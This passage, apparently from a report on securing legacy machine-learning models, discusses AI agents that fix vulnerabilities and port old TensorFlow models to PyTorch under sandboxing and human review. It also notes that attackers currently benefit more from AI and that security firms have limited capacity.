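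Repairs are also getting easier. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that fixes software vulnerabilities. An agent like this could adapt a fix from the current TensorFlow to an older version, work that Google has largely stopped doing. Someone would still have to test the result and install it.

AI agents could be especially useful for replacing old models. Even if the original source code is lost, an agent can often write equivalent PyTorch code from the graph, load the weights and compare the two models' predictions on thousands of inputs. It should do this in a sandbox, and a person should review any file or network operation before the agent copies it into the new version. Approval would take as long as before, so the total cost would fall proportionally less than the programming cost.

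David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an AI agent try things and fail, but a company can't let one experiment on a server that customers depend on. This matters less for SavedModels than for most systems, because a company can copy the model to an isolated machine and let the agent examine it there.

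Companies may find it harder to get outside help. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms lack the capacity to handle the rise in attacks, although others disagree. Firms busy with ongoing break-ins are unlikely to spend much time on an old image classifier that still appears to work. Its owner can start with a cheap automated audit if they know the model exists.
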